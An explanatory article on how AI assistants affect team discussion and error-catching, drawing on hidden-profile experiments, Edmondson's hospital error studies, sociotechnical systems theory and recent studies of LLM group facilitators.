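# How AI assistants change discussion, disagreement and error-catching in work teams

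## How do work teams catch their own mistakes?

A generative AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that writes text, answers questions or produces computer code on request. Most are built on a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned from very large amounts of text. Many people use an assistant on their own, but assistants are also becoming part of group work. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes people who bring their assistants into meetings and organisations that put a shared one into the team's workspace.

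An AI assistant can change who speaks in a team, whom people ask for help and who checks whose work, and so which mistakes the team finds in time. Researchers have studied how teams catch mistakes without AI for about forty years. Much of what they know comes from studies of hospital wards and of laboratory groups that had to pick the best of several options.

### From noticing to acting

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, begins with a patient recovering from heart surgery. An evening nurse found a bag of lidocaine, a drug for irregular heartbeat, hanging in place of heparin, which prevents blood clots. By then the patient had been on the unit for more than 24 hours, and at least six professionals had been responsible for the patient's care since the prescription. One of them had presumably hung the wrong bag, and the others had not noticed. Edmondson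 considers their failure to catch the error no less critical than the error itself.

For a team to correct an error, someone has to notice it and say so, the others have to take in the message, and the team has to act on it.

Teams miss mistakes when nobody looks for them, or when everyone assumes that a colleague already has. A similar problem with machines is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to take the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite evidence to the contrary. An example is a pharmacist who finds a dose odd but lets it pass because the checking software didn't flag it.

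People who notice a mistake may keep quiet. Derickson, Fishman and Osatuke (2015), in *Psychological safety and error reporting within Veterans Health Administration hospitals*, found that a substantial minority of staff would not report an error. A person who speaks up may find that colleagues have already made up their minds, or that they doubt a problem only one of them has seen. Acting on a problem can also fail, often undramatically. For example, a nurse finds the supply cupboard empty and borrows from the next ward. The patient gets what he needs, but the cupboard is empty again the next day.

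Because these steps come one after another, even occasional failures at each step compound. If each of the four succeeds nine times in ten, the team corrects only about two errors in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). For the same reason, a tool that helps people notice more errors will do little for a team whose members don't speak up about them.

### The hidden profile

Laboratory research is most informative about the middle of this sequence, where one person knows something and the group has to learn it. The standard task in this research is the hidden profile, in which each member's own information points away from the best option and the group can identify that option only by pooling what its members know. Facts that every member knows before the discussion are called shared information, and those that only one member knows are called private information.

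Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked groups of four students at Miami University to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, based on other students' earlier ratings of the candidates' traits and policies. In some groups, every member read all the information about all three candidates. In the others, each member read all of A's weak points but only some of A's strong ones. Each member got a different set of strong points, so the four together still had all the information. The researchers warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

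Of the 18 groups in which everyone had read everything, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups with divided information, 18% did.

Discussion mostly made the problem worse instead of correcting it. Stasser and Titus had arranged the facts in one set of groups so that members would lean towards candidate B, and the share who preferred B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards. After the discussion, the students remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had known those points from the start. Their recall of the winner's bad points, many of which a single member could have revealed, did not improve significantly. Seven groups with divided information did choose A, but all seven happened to include at least two members who had favoured A from the beginning.

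The students may have had different tastes in politicians, or cared little about an imaginary election. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, addressed both possibilities by giving each characteristic a rating, which left less room for taste, and by paying participants for choosing the best candidate. Their groups still found that candidate less often than random guessing would have.

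The result also holds outside student elections. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007), in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, reviewed experiments on hiring, medical diagnosis, criminal investigation and economic decisions, some with experienced practitioners. Groups without special support mostly solved 0% to 30% of hidden profiles.

In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report two correlations from the same meta-analysis in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. Groups that brought up more of their private information made better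 decisions (a correlation of 0.56). How much they focused their discussion on private information was less closely related to decision quality (0.25). Squared, these correlations correspond to about 31% and 6% of the variation in decision quality.

So whether a private fact comes up at all seems to matter more than how long the group discusses it. These are correlations, and careful groups may both share more and reason better. But Winquist and Larson (1998, *Information pooling*) found a similar pattern within a single experiment. Their three-person groups spent more of the discussion on shared information, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected decision quality.

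### Why the facts stay hidden

Brodbeck and colleagues explain these failures with their information asymmetries model. According to the model, exchanging information cannot improve the decision in many meetings, because every member's own information already points to the best option and a quick vote will find it. Discussion helps when the members' separate knowledge points to one option and their combined knowledge points to another. The group then has to treat all the facts evenly, but several habits prevent it from doing so.

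Groups discuss shared information more than information only one member has, partly because more people can bring it up. Suppose each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. The chance that a fact comes up is then 30% if one person knows it and 76% if all four do, since all four would have to leave it out (1 − 0.7⁴). Once someone has mentioned a fact, the group is also more likely to repeat it if it was shared.

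Longer discussions should bring out more private information, because members eventually run out of shared facts to mention. Groups that hurry to a vote never reach that stage. Brodbeck and colleagues cite an experiment by Gigone and Hastie in which groups made 36 decisions in 56 minutes on average and did little except compare opinions. However, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch analysed 72 studies covering 4,795 groups, and The Psychologist reported that the groups which talked more tended to share less private information. The two findings are compatible, because a given discussion may become more informative as it goes on, while talkative groups may be the ones that keep repeating what everyone already knows.

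People also defend their first preference. They may want to look consistent, or think meetings are for arguing for their choice. They also find facts more credible when those facts support their preference. Announcing preferences early makes this worse. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 61% of participants solved a hidden profile when they didn't know the others' preferences, compared with 28% when they did. Among face-to-face groups, 40% of those told to exchange facts before preferences succeeded, compared with 7% of those that began with preferences.

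Faulmüller and colleagues calculated that almost half of all groups would fail even if their members shared every fact, because people judge new facts by how well they fit the choice they favored before the discussion.

The third habit is to trust facts that others confirm. Colleagues can confirm a fact they have also read, but not one that only the speaker knows. Brodbeck and colleagues report that people rate a fact more favourably when others can back it up, whether they already knew it or first heard it in the discussion.

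A nurse who alone has seen the wrong bag is in much the same position as a participant in a laboratory study who knows a fact the rest of the group doesn't. Nobody can confirm the observation on the spot, and it contradicts what the others believe about the patient. The comparison is imperfect because a colleague can confirm some errors by walking over to look, which is impossible with a fact about an imaginary candidate. Laboratory groups also typically consist of strangers who meet once, without a boss or a shared history.

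Real teams have a history, and some of it helps them catch mistakes. For example, members may have developed transactive memory, a working knowledge of who on the team knows what. In the experiments that Brodbeck and colleagues reviewed, groups whose members knew each other's areas of expertise discussed more private information and solved hidden profiles more often. When people know which colleague is the expert on drug interactions, they have reason to ask that colleague and to believe an answer they cannot check. Genuine disagreement at the start can also help, apparently more than an appointed devil's advocate.

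### Errors made and errors admitted

A shared history can also teach people to keep quiet. Someone who admits a mistake or asks for help may look incompetent to those who decide on promotions. The opposite condition is psychological safety. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) gave the term its usual definition, a belief shared in a team that members can take risks such as speaking up or admitting a mistake without being punished or embarrassed. This differs from closeness, which can make members less willing to contradict one another because they value harmony.

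Edmondson had come upon the idea through a result that was the opposite of what she expected. In the 1996 study, she predicted that hospital units with better leadership and better working relations would have fewer drug errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They counted errors that had harmed patients and errors that could have. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units.

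The units that scored better in the survey had more detected errors. The rate of detected errors correlated at 0.74 with how well the nurse manager coached the staff, and equally strongly with the quality of relationships in the unit.

Edmondson thought good teams probably hid fewer mistakes, though they may have made more. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, observed and interviewed staff in all eight units and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking matched the error rates closely, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine later described managers in the more open units who discussed their own mistakes with staff.

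Good coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that the investigators knew of only because someone had volunteered them. For errors that also showed up in the charts, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. This pattern would fit with good managers affecting how openly staff report errors more than how careless they are. But with only eight units, the difference between the two correlations could be chance, and the direct survey measure of willingness to report did not correlate significantly with the error rate.

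Whatever explains the results in these eight units, the number of errors on record is the number people made multiplied by the share that came to light. A ward with 10 errors, 8 of them recorded, looks twice as bad as a ward with 20 errors, 4 of them recorded. Edmondson concedes that her data cannot separate the two quantities, and that in most real workplaces nobody can. A rise in reported errors may therefore be good news, and a fall may mean that people have stopped talking about them. The same problem applies to any workplace that counts its errors before and after it brings in an AI assistant.

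### Six jobs for an assistant

How an assistant affects whether people notice a mistake, speak up about it, listen to each other and act depends on its role in the team. The same product may be used in several roles in a single day, but the risks differ by role.

An AI assistant used as a private aid answers one person, and nobody else sees the exchange. It may help that person spot a mistake, but colleagues will learn of the mistake only if that person tells them. An assistant used as a shared facilitator writes to the whole group and steers the discussion without supplying the answer. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) distinguish between process, such as keeping time or inviting a quiet member to speak, and content, such as recommending an option. The two roles can overlap. Córdova and colleagues tested one facilitator that addressed the group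 and another that sent its prompts to each member privately.

An assistant can also be a team member with information of its own. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave a ChatGPT-based system facts relevant to the team's decision. The humans had to get those facts from it and decide whether to believe them, much as they would with a colleague's private information.

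A note-taker only records or summarises what people said, but if the summary leaves out the one objection raised in a meeting, people are less likely to act on that objection later.

When an AI assistant drafts a report or writes code, the people who used to do that work now check it. Noticing mistakes becomes a large part of their job, and automation bias makes this harder. When the assistant instead reviews people's work, it may find errors they missed. But if it finds none, a tired colleague may decide to skip a second look.

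## What does sociotechnical systems theory predict about adding an assistant?

The same assistant may help one team find its mistakes and hinder another, depending on how each team divides up its work. Proponents of sociotechnical systems theory try to explain such differences by arguing that people and technology in a workplace shape each other, and that anyone who changes one must also redesign the other. They developed the idea in British coal mines after the Second World War.

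### The coal face

In the late 1940s British mines were mechanising, but output was not keeping up. Eric Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that miners were leaving in large numbers for factory jobs and that absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. Trist worked at the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for applied social research. In 1951 he and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a study of how mechanisation had affected the miners' work groups, based on long interviews with 20 miners and talks with managers and trainers.

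Before coal mining was mechanised, a small group of miners did the whole job of getting coal from its part of the seam. These groups supervised themselves and set their own targets, and each miner could do several tasks, according to *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (Walker, Stanton and colleagues, 2008). The mechanised "longwall" method opened up a much longer coal face and spread the work over a cycle of three shifts. One shift got the coal, and the other two prepared the face and moved the equipment. Each miner now had a single task, and supervisors took over coordinating the work.

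If one shift prepared the coal face badly, the next could not get the coal out. Grote (2002) says the new system's main weakness was that workers didn't coordinate directly when a problem in one task affected another. They lacked the skills to help with each other's tasks and had little reason to try, since managers paid them only for their own. Trist and Bamforth found that shifts that rarely met blamed each other for problems.

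Bamforth had also come across an exception in a new seam at his old colliery in South Yorkshire. Miners there had returned to working in small groups that swapped tasks and shifts among themselves, although the mine was now more mechanised. Accidents and absences were rare, and output was high. Trist concluded that managers had chosen the longwall organisation and that the machinery had not required it. This led to the theory's central claim, that performance depends on how well the equipment and the organisation of the people fit each other. Designing the two together is called joint optimisation.

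The Tavistock researchers got a better test in the Durham coalfield in the 1950s, when they compared two longwall faces with similar equipment, conditions and workers. On one, groups of 40 to 50 miners decided among themselves who did which job on which shift. Trist reports that this face produced 25% more coal at lower cost, with half the accidents, sickness and absenteeism. This was a single comparison by researchers who favoured the group method, and people who work out their own arrangement may try harder to make it succeed. But it shows that results can differ widely even with similar machinery. If a study finds that an AI assistant improves or harms teamwork, the result may likewise depend on how the work was organised around the assistant.

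### Controlling errors near their source

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, turned this experience into a set of design principles in 1976. Mumford lists nine of them in *Socio-Technical Design*. The most important one for catching mistakes is about variances, Cherns's term for deviations from an expected norm or standard. If a team can't eliminate a variance, it should control it as close as possible to where it arises, and the group that experiences the problem should solve it.

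Suppose an analyst types a cost in thousands into a spreadsheet that uses millions. If the analyst notices, they can fix it in a few seconds. If nobody notices until a colleague has built a budget on the figure and a manager has approved it, several people have to redo their work. Whoever notices that the budget looks odd may not know which figure is wrong, because only the analyst saw the original invoice.

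Cherns also recommended minimal critical specification, which means that managers should specify only what is essential. They might insist that somebody compares every figure with its source, but let the team decide who does it and when. A detailed procedure covers only the problems its writer foresaw, and people who meet a new problem need some freedom to deal with it.

Several other principles support these two. Information should go first to the people who can act on it, so a group should see its own error figures before head office does. Members should have more skills than their daily tasks require, so that they can understand a colleague's problem and step in. Boundaries between groups should not stop people from sharing knowledge. Cherns revised the list in 1987, and the version in Morita (2007), a Japanese history of the principles, includes one on power and authority. A nurse who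 sees the wrong drug hanging by a bed can control the error at its source only with the authority to stop the infusion.

Cherns's principle of controlling errors at their source is good advice about who should fix a visible problem, but it helps less with problems that the people who caused them cannot see, and this limit matters for AI. People who misread a label once may well misread it again, so some mistakes need an independent check, a review whose chance of missing an error does not depend on whether an earlier step missed it.

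The last of the 1976 principles is that design never ends. Trist gives the example of a textile mill in Ahmedabad, India, where weavers had taken responsibility for groups of looms. In the non-automatic weaving sheds, the old way of working gradually returned after training lapsed and new managers arrived who knew little about the change. A team with an AI assistant faces this problem sooner, because a way of checking one model's work may not suit its successor a few months later.

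Much office work lacks the fixed sequence of steps found in mines and mills. In the 1980s Calvin Pava adapted the theory to such work by treating deliberations, the discussions in which people settle an open question, as the thing to design. *Sociotechnical Systems Design for the “Digital Coal Mines”* (Austrom and Ordowich, 2018) describes Pava's focus as collaboration between very different people, with the disagreement and conflict this involves. This implies that when a team adopts an assistant, the design should cover who consults it, at what point in a discussion, and who sees the answer.

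### One scanner, two hospitals

New technology can also rearrange a team without anyone planning it. For *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986), Stephen Barley observed radiology departments at two hospitals that had begun using the same type of CT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. With the older equipment, the radiologists, who are doctors, knew more than the technologists who operated the machines, and told them what to do.

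At one hospital, the technologists had used CT scanners before, but most of the radiologists had little experience with them. The technologists were soon explaining images to the doctors, often as tactful hints. The role reversal embarrassed both sides. The radiologists began to avoid the scanner, and the technologists made more of the routine decisions themselves.

At the other hospital, the technologists were the beginners. The radiologists gave orders, reversed them and sometimes took over the controls, so the technologists learned to ask before doing anything. They later became more independent, but less so than the technologists at the first hospital. *Institution and Action*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Barley's work, describes how the radiologists eventually deferred to the technologists because the technologists understood the equipment and they did not.

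Barley followed only two departments, and they differed in more than their staff's experience. Still, the observations make it unlikely that the scanner alone determined who instructed whom. They also show a risk for error-catching, because a hint protects a doctor's standing but is easier to miss than a plain correction.

More people can use an AI assistant than a scanner, since anyone on the team can type a question. The scarce expertise is more likely to be in recognizing when its answers are wrong, and the person who has it may not be the most senior.

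### What automation leaves to people

Trist mentions that by around 1960, Tavistock researchers had found workers in chemical plants and power stations who no longer handled the product. These workers watched, interpreted and adjusted a process that mostly ran by itself. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this kind of job can be harder than the one it replaced. The main irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on the operator.

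One reason is that designers automate the parts of a job they understand well enough. The operator keeps the rest, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks" in a passage quoted by Inner Airmanship's *Isn't It Ironic, Don't You Think* (2018). These tasks include handling rare situations that nobody anticipated. The operator also gets less practice. People learn how a process behaves by running it, and they lose physical and mental skills they don't use. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have this experience.

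Even motivated people cannot pay close attention for long to something that almost never goes wrong. They may also be unable to judge what they see. If a company lets a computer make decisions because it makes them better than people do, a person who disagrees with one has no obvious way to tell who is right.

The comparison with an AI assistant is imperfect because Bainbridge wrote mostly about industrial processes, where an operator may have to take over quickly. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) stresses that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. A draft report can wait until somebody has time to read it, but an invented figure in it looks just like a real one, whereas a failing plant often sets off an alarm. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, applies Bainbridge's argument to office work in which AI agents do the job and a person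 is supposed to step in when something goes wrong.

Researchers have also begun to apply the wider theory to generative AI, though so far more through argument and case studies than through tests. *Leveraging socio-technical systems to tackle grand challenges* (Davis, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) describes Quenda-bot, a construction robot that drives long screws into timber boards. The engineers first treated it as a purely technical project. But the robot could not move around a building site safely without supervision, so it had to work alongside people, and sociotechnical researchers joined the team. People and the robot together installed screws faster and more accurately than experienced workers did. In later robots, the developers used large language models to make communication more natural.

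The project exposed a problem with accountability that also applies to offices. Safety on a building site depends partly on people knowing that they will answer for their mistakes, and a robot doesn't understand accountability or sanctions. If a team treats an assistant as a member, it has to decide which human answers for the assistant's part of the work. One of the theory's main recommendations is to involve the users, but the developers consulted no construction workers, only other people from the industry.

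### Five predictions

Trist, Cherns, Barley and Bainbridge were not writing about AI assistants, but their reasoning leads to five predictions about a team that adopts one.

The theory predicts that people who know how to use the assistant and when to doubt it will do more of the team's talking. A junior member with this skill would speak more and get more questions, while a manager with it would get more deference from the others than before. Researchers would need to test this by measuring everyone's skill before the assistant arrives and then recording who talks in meetings. The prediction is wrong if each person's share of the talk stays the same, or if the shares change in the same way regardless of who has the skill.

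The theory predicts that people with a private assistant will ask their colleagues fewer questions. A colleague who is asked a question also learns what the other person is working on, and may see a flaw in the plan. The longwall miners lost this kind of contact when managers split up their groups. Over time, team members should become worse at saying who knows what. The effect should be weaker with a shared assistant, because everyone sees the questions. The prediction would be weakened if people kept asking each other as often as before, or if the only questions they stopped asking were trivial and they could still name the right expert.

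The prediction is that people will catch a smaller share of an assistant's mistakes when it makes fewer of them, partly because the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. To test whether people also pay less attention, researchers could plant identical errors in the work of a mostly accurate assistant and a less accurate one. If people catch as many of the planted errors in both cases, Bainbridge's worry about monitoring does not apply here. Even if the prediction is right, the finished work may contain fewer errors. Suppose the assistant's errors fall from ten per report to two, while the share that people catch falls from 80% to 50%. The number of uncaught errors still falls from two to one.

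**Skill.** People who leave a task to the assistant should become worse at doing it alone, and therefore worse at noticing when the assistant does it badly. The effect should be largest for beginners, who may never learn the task. To test this, researchers could compare users with similar people who had worked without an assistant for the same period, and have both groups do the task and check a flawed example of it. If both groups did equally well on both tasks, that would contradict the prediction. If the users had become worse at doing the task but not at checking it, only the prediction about doing it would hold. A study of a few weeks would be too short to tell, because experienced staff may keep their old skills for years. Researchers should fix the period in advance, because the prediction can't be tested if they can always say it needs more time.

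**Distance between an error and its discovery.** This could be measured in hours, or in the number of people who handled the work in between. An assistant that drafts should increase the distance, because people who work through a calculation themselves can notice a slip as they make it, while people who receive a finished one have to look for it. An assistant that reviews work while the author is still working on it should reduce the distance. It would count against the theory if the assistant's role made no difference, or if drafting assistants shortened the distance. Researchers would have to trace each error back to the version of the document in which it first appeared, because error counts alone are as ambiguous here as in Edmondson's hospital units.

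Cherns's advice on specification implies that a team free to change how it uses its assistant should find errors sooner than a team with the same assistant that follows a detailed procedure from head office. If the second team finds them just as soon, the advice may not carry over from mines to assistants.

### Wise after the event

The main criticism of sociotechnical theory is that it explains outcomes more easily than it forecasts them. If a new system fails, one can nearly always find some mismatch between the technology and the people. For example, the claim that the machine changes who has authority fits what happened at both of Barley's hospitals. Only a more specific claim, such as that authority goes to whoever already understands the machine, could have turned out to be false.

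The published studies of sociotechnical redesign don't help much, because they report so few failures that it is hard to tell which part of a redesign made the difference. Walker and colleagues discuss three reviews, covering 58, 134 and 17 studies, that found overwhelmingly positive results. One of the reviews warned that researchers had reported almost nothing but successes. Walker and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may be inherent in complex systems, where one often cannot trace an effect to a specific cause. That may be true, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

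Some supporters have tried to make the theory more precise. *What To Do When You Can't Have It All* presents a version as modelling software, which more than 50 industrial sites in the United States have used. This use shows that managers found the software helpful, but not that its forecasts were accurate.

In *Advancing socio-technical systems thinking*, Davis, Challenger and colleagues (2014) agree that their field should make more predictions, and answer the criticism with two cases. The first is the National Programme for IT, a very large computer project in England's National Health Service. In 2007, sociotechnical researchers warned that the programme involved clinicians too little, neglected the redesign of jobs and processes, and relied too much on technology to drive change. Independent reports confirmed all three problems. However, one of those reports, by a parliamentary committee,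 also dates from 2007, about five years into the programme, so the researchers were partly describing problems that were already visible.

The second case is the 2012 London Olympics. Before the Games, researchers identified factors common to three earlier disasters, including the 1989 crush at the Hillsborough football stadium, and used them to map risks to crowd safety. The map could help planners whether or not anything on it happened, but it is a weak test of the theory. It contains about 40 possible problems, including "lack of leadership" and "inadequate planning and preparation", with no estimate of how likely each one was. It would be hard to run an event of that size without at least a few of them. By contrast, an experiment with planted errors could disprove the prediction about checking within weeks, by showing that people check an accurate assistant as carefully as an inaccurate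 one.

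## Does an assistant help a team use what only one member knows?

Researchers have begun to test AI assistants in groups working on a hidden profile, a task that members can solve only by pooling what they know. Three such experiments produced different results. In one, an AI facilitator got groups to share more facts, but their decisions didn't improve. In another, groups with an AI facilitator agreed on the right answer more than half the time, compared with a third without one. In the third, an assistant with information of its own helped a great deal when it had all the facts, but not at all when it had only some.

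### Five views of three cities

Alsobay and colleagues asked groups of five to decide which of three invented cities should host an international sporting event. The researchers wrote ten facts about each city, some in its favour (friendly residents), some against it (high humidity) and some neutral (a local biotech industry). If a city gains a point for each fact in its favour and loses one for each fact against it, Eldoron is clearly the best choice when all 30 facts are counted. But each member received only 14 or 15 of the facts, and the researchers divided them so that every member would see Myloria in the lead.

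| City | Score for Blue | Score for Orange | Score for Green, Pink and Red (each) | Score on all 30 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldoron | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Myloria | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Cragnio | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If these five people vote straight away, Myloria wins unanimously. Averaging their scores doesn't help, because Myloria gets 3, Cragnio 1.8 and Eldoron 1.4. The facts in Eldoron's favour are scattered across the group, so no member sees more than two of its six points. Pink, for example, has Eldoron two points behind Myloria. If colleagues mention two more good facts about Eldoron, the cities are level, and a third puts Eldoron ahead.

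The researchers recruited 1,475 people online in the United States and randomly assigned them to 281 groups, which discussed the cities by text chat for ten minutes. Seventy groups had no help. Another 71 saw a message at the start that encouraged everyone to share what they knew. In 70 groups a sixth participant acted as facilitator, and in the last 70 the facilitator was the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The human and AI facilitators had the same main instructions, which were to get everyone to share what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities. The AI sent a message every 90 seconds and replied whenever somebody addressed it.

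The AI facilitator got groups to share more facts. They mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, without sending more messages. Much of the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have added nothing. In 61% of the groups with the AI, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of the groups without help and 47% of those with a human facilitator.

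But the decisions were no better. Eldoron won in 23% of the groups with the AI and 31% of the groups without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With about 70 groups on each side, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 23 percentage points to a gain of about 6. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the facilitator did harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

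One reason is that the extra facts hardly changed which city the discussion favoured. Alsobay and colleagues calculated which city each group would have chosen by simply scoring the facts its members mentioned. That city was Eldoron for 63% of the groups with the AI and 60% of the groups without help. The extra facts, about three in total, averaged about one for each of the three cities, and some were neutral, whereas Pink needed three good facts about Eldoron alone.

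Many groups also had the right facts and still chose Myloria. Facts about Myloria seem to have influenced the choice more than facts about Eldoron. The odds that a group would choose Eldoron over Myloria were about 1.5 times as high when Eldoron's score in the discussion was a point higher, and about 2.1 times as high when Myloria's score was a point lower. This would fit with people defending their initial preference, since all five members had started out preferring Myloria.

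### Summary, nudge or objection

Córdova and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as publications or teaching. All three members saw four of the attributes, and each member saw two more that the others could not. The researchers told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, and participants had to show that they understood this before continuing. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings, and B and C had three each.

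In each group, the first member's own information favoured candidate A, the second's favoured B and the third's favoured C. One person in every group therefore had reason to prefer the right candidate from the start, whereas no member would in a strict hidden profile.

A third of the groups had no AI help. In another third, each member had an AI facilitator whose messages nobody else saw. In the rest, one facilitator wrote to the whole group. Both versions ran on GPT-5 and worked in the same way.

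The system checked the chat every ten seconds. When it found a new message, GPT-5 read the discussion and scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment. A summary scored higher when members were discussing several things at once or repeating themselves. A nudge scored higher when a member had gone quiet or had praised a candidate without naming any attribute. A devil's advocate message, which makes the case for a rival candidate, scored higher when everyone agreed quickly without considering alternatives. An intervention scored lower if the group had just received one of the same kind or the discussion had only just begun.

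If no score was above 70, the system sent nothing. Otherwise GPT-5 wrote a message of the highest-scoring type, in fewer than 75 words. The system then checked the chat again, and if someone had posted in the meantime, it discarded the message and started again with the updated discussion. Suppose two members have nearly settled on B, and the third hasn't written anything for ten messages. The scores might be 40 for a summary, 85 for a nudge and 65 for a devil's advocate message, so the quiet member would get a friendly request to contribute.

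The facilitators didn't have the candidates' ratings and couldn't look up the answer, but they had more to work with than the facilitator in the cities experiment. The shared facilitator's instructions listed which member had information on which attributes, so it could ask the right person about, say, funding. A private facilitator's list covered only its own user. The instructions for both also included a template for summaries that counted each candidate's exceptional ratings. Córdova and colleagues describe this as support for the process of deciding. The facilitators did leave the choice to the group, but a running count of the ratings that determine the right answer is a lot of help.

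Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for A, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with private facilitators and the same number with a shared one. Each version improved the result by 24 percentage points, but with so few groups the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 44. The researchers also had to exclude 48 other groups, mostly because a member never cast a final vote. This could bias the result if the facilitators affected who dropped out.

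The private and shared facilitators seem to have helped in different ways. Groups with a shared facilitator brought up an average of 2.3 private facts about A, compared with 1.7 in groups without help. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, which may not be a real increase. But they repeated public facts (those every member already knew) about half as often as groups without help, after adjusting for how much they talked and how many different facts they covered.

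Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members of each group had seen enough evidence, from their own information and the chat, to make A the best choice. At least two members had seen enough in 23 of the groups with a shared facilitator, 18 of the groups without help and 13 of the groups with private facilitators. Yet the groups with private facilitators were right as often as those with a shared one. In 15 of their 26 correct decisions, at most one member had seen enough evidence to prefer A.

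The others in those 15 groups apparently went along with a colleague, perhaps believing someone who said that A was exceptional in three areas without listing them. Córdova and colleagues suggest that a private facilitator may have repeated facts that its user would otherwise have dismissed. These subgroups are small, and the researchers analyzed them only post hoc. If the pattern is real, a facilitator can improve a decision without getting members to share more facts, by making them more willing to act on what one of them knows.

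Participants preferred the shared facilitator and rated it significantly higher on seven of eight questions. Some of those with private facilitators disliked that each member got different messages.

### More agreement, right and wrong

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for A. A facilitator could therefore raise the score by improving people's judgement or simply by getting more groups to agree. Readers can calculate from the paper's odds ratios how many groups were unanimous, and so how many unanimously chose a wrong candidate.

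| Final vote | No facilitator | Private | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

The groups with facilitators produced more unanimous wrong answers, although an increase from 8 to 11 or 12 could be chance. Among the groups that agreed, the share that were right hardly changed, from 65% without a facilitator to 70% with private ones and 68% with a shared one. If the facilitators had made agreement more common but no more reliable, there would have been about 24 or 25 correct groups in each condition with facilitators, and there were 26. Almost all the improvement could therefore come from more groups reaching agreement.

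That can still be a benefit, because groups that would otherwise have stayed split are probably the harder cases, and most of the additional agreement was on A. But a split vote is also a sign to a manager that something may be unresolved. Half of the groups without help split, compared with fewer than one in five of the groups with help. In every condition, about a third of the unanimous votes were wrong.

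Pay may have contributed, because each participant earned a $1.50 bonus on top of $2.80 only if the whole group voted for the best candidate. An outnumbered participant with doubts could therefore earn nothing extra by holding out. The bonus was the same in all three conditions, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them, but the facilitators may have made the majority's view easier to see.

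AI facilitators don't always increase agreement. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three discuss how to divide a real donation budget among charities, a question without a right answer. Their second experiment had 675 participants and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the facilitator. Groups with a facilitator came no closer to agreement than groups without one, but the facilitators shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. In a hidden profile, researchers can check whether such a shift is towards the right answer.

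*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used 462 live conversations to test an AI facilitator that had learned from earlier discussions. The study judged the facilitator on measures such as comfort, friction and agreement, which don't show whether groups decided correctly.

### An assistant with facts of its own

The facilitators had to get every fact from the people in the chat. Zercher and colleagues instead gave the assistant information to contribute. Their teams of students in Germany had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best pilot, Gamma, had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Team members had ten minutes to memorise their own share of these 40 facts and then talked face to face for up to half an hour.

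Twenty-five teams of three worked without AI. In 28 other teams, three people could use a laptop to consult Alex, a chatbot that had all 40 facts. In the last 28, Alex replaced the third member. It had only the facts that this person would have received, and those facts led it to recommend one of the wrong pilots. Alex ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The researchers introduced it as part of the team but didn't say how much information it had.

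Teams without AI chose Gamma 28% of the time, barely better than picking one of the four at random. Teams with the fully informed Alex chose it 68% of the time, and teams with the partly informed Alex chose it 29% of the time.

The fully informed Alex could solve the problem by itself, since the researchers had also told it to compare good points with bad ones. Of the 22 teams that got it to list all its facts, 18 chose Gamma, compared with 1 of the 6 that didn't. Those 22 teams may simply have been more careful. Alex also helped when people forgot facts, but that help matters less at work, where people can usually look things up.

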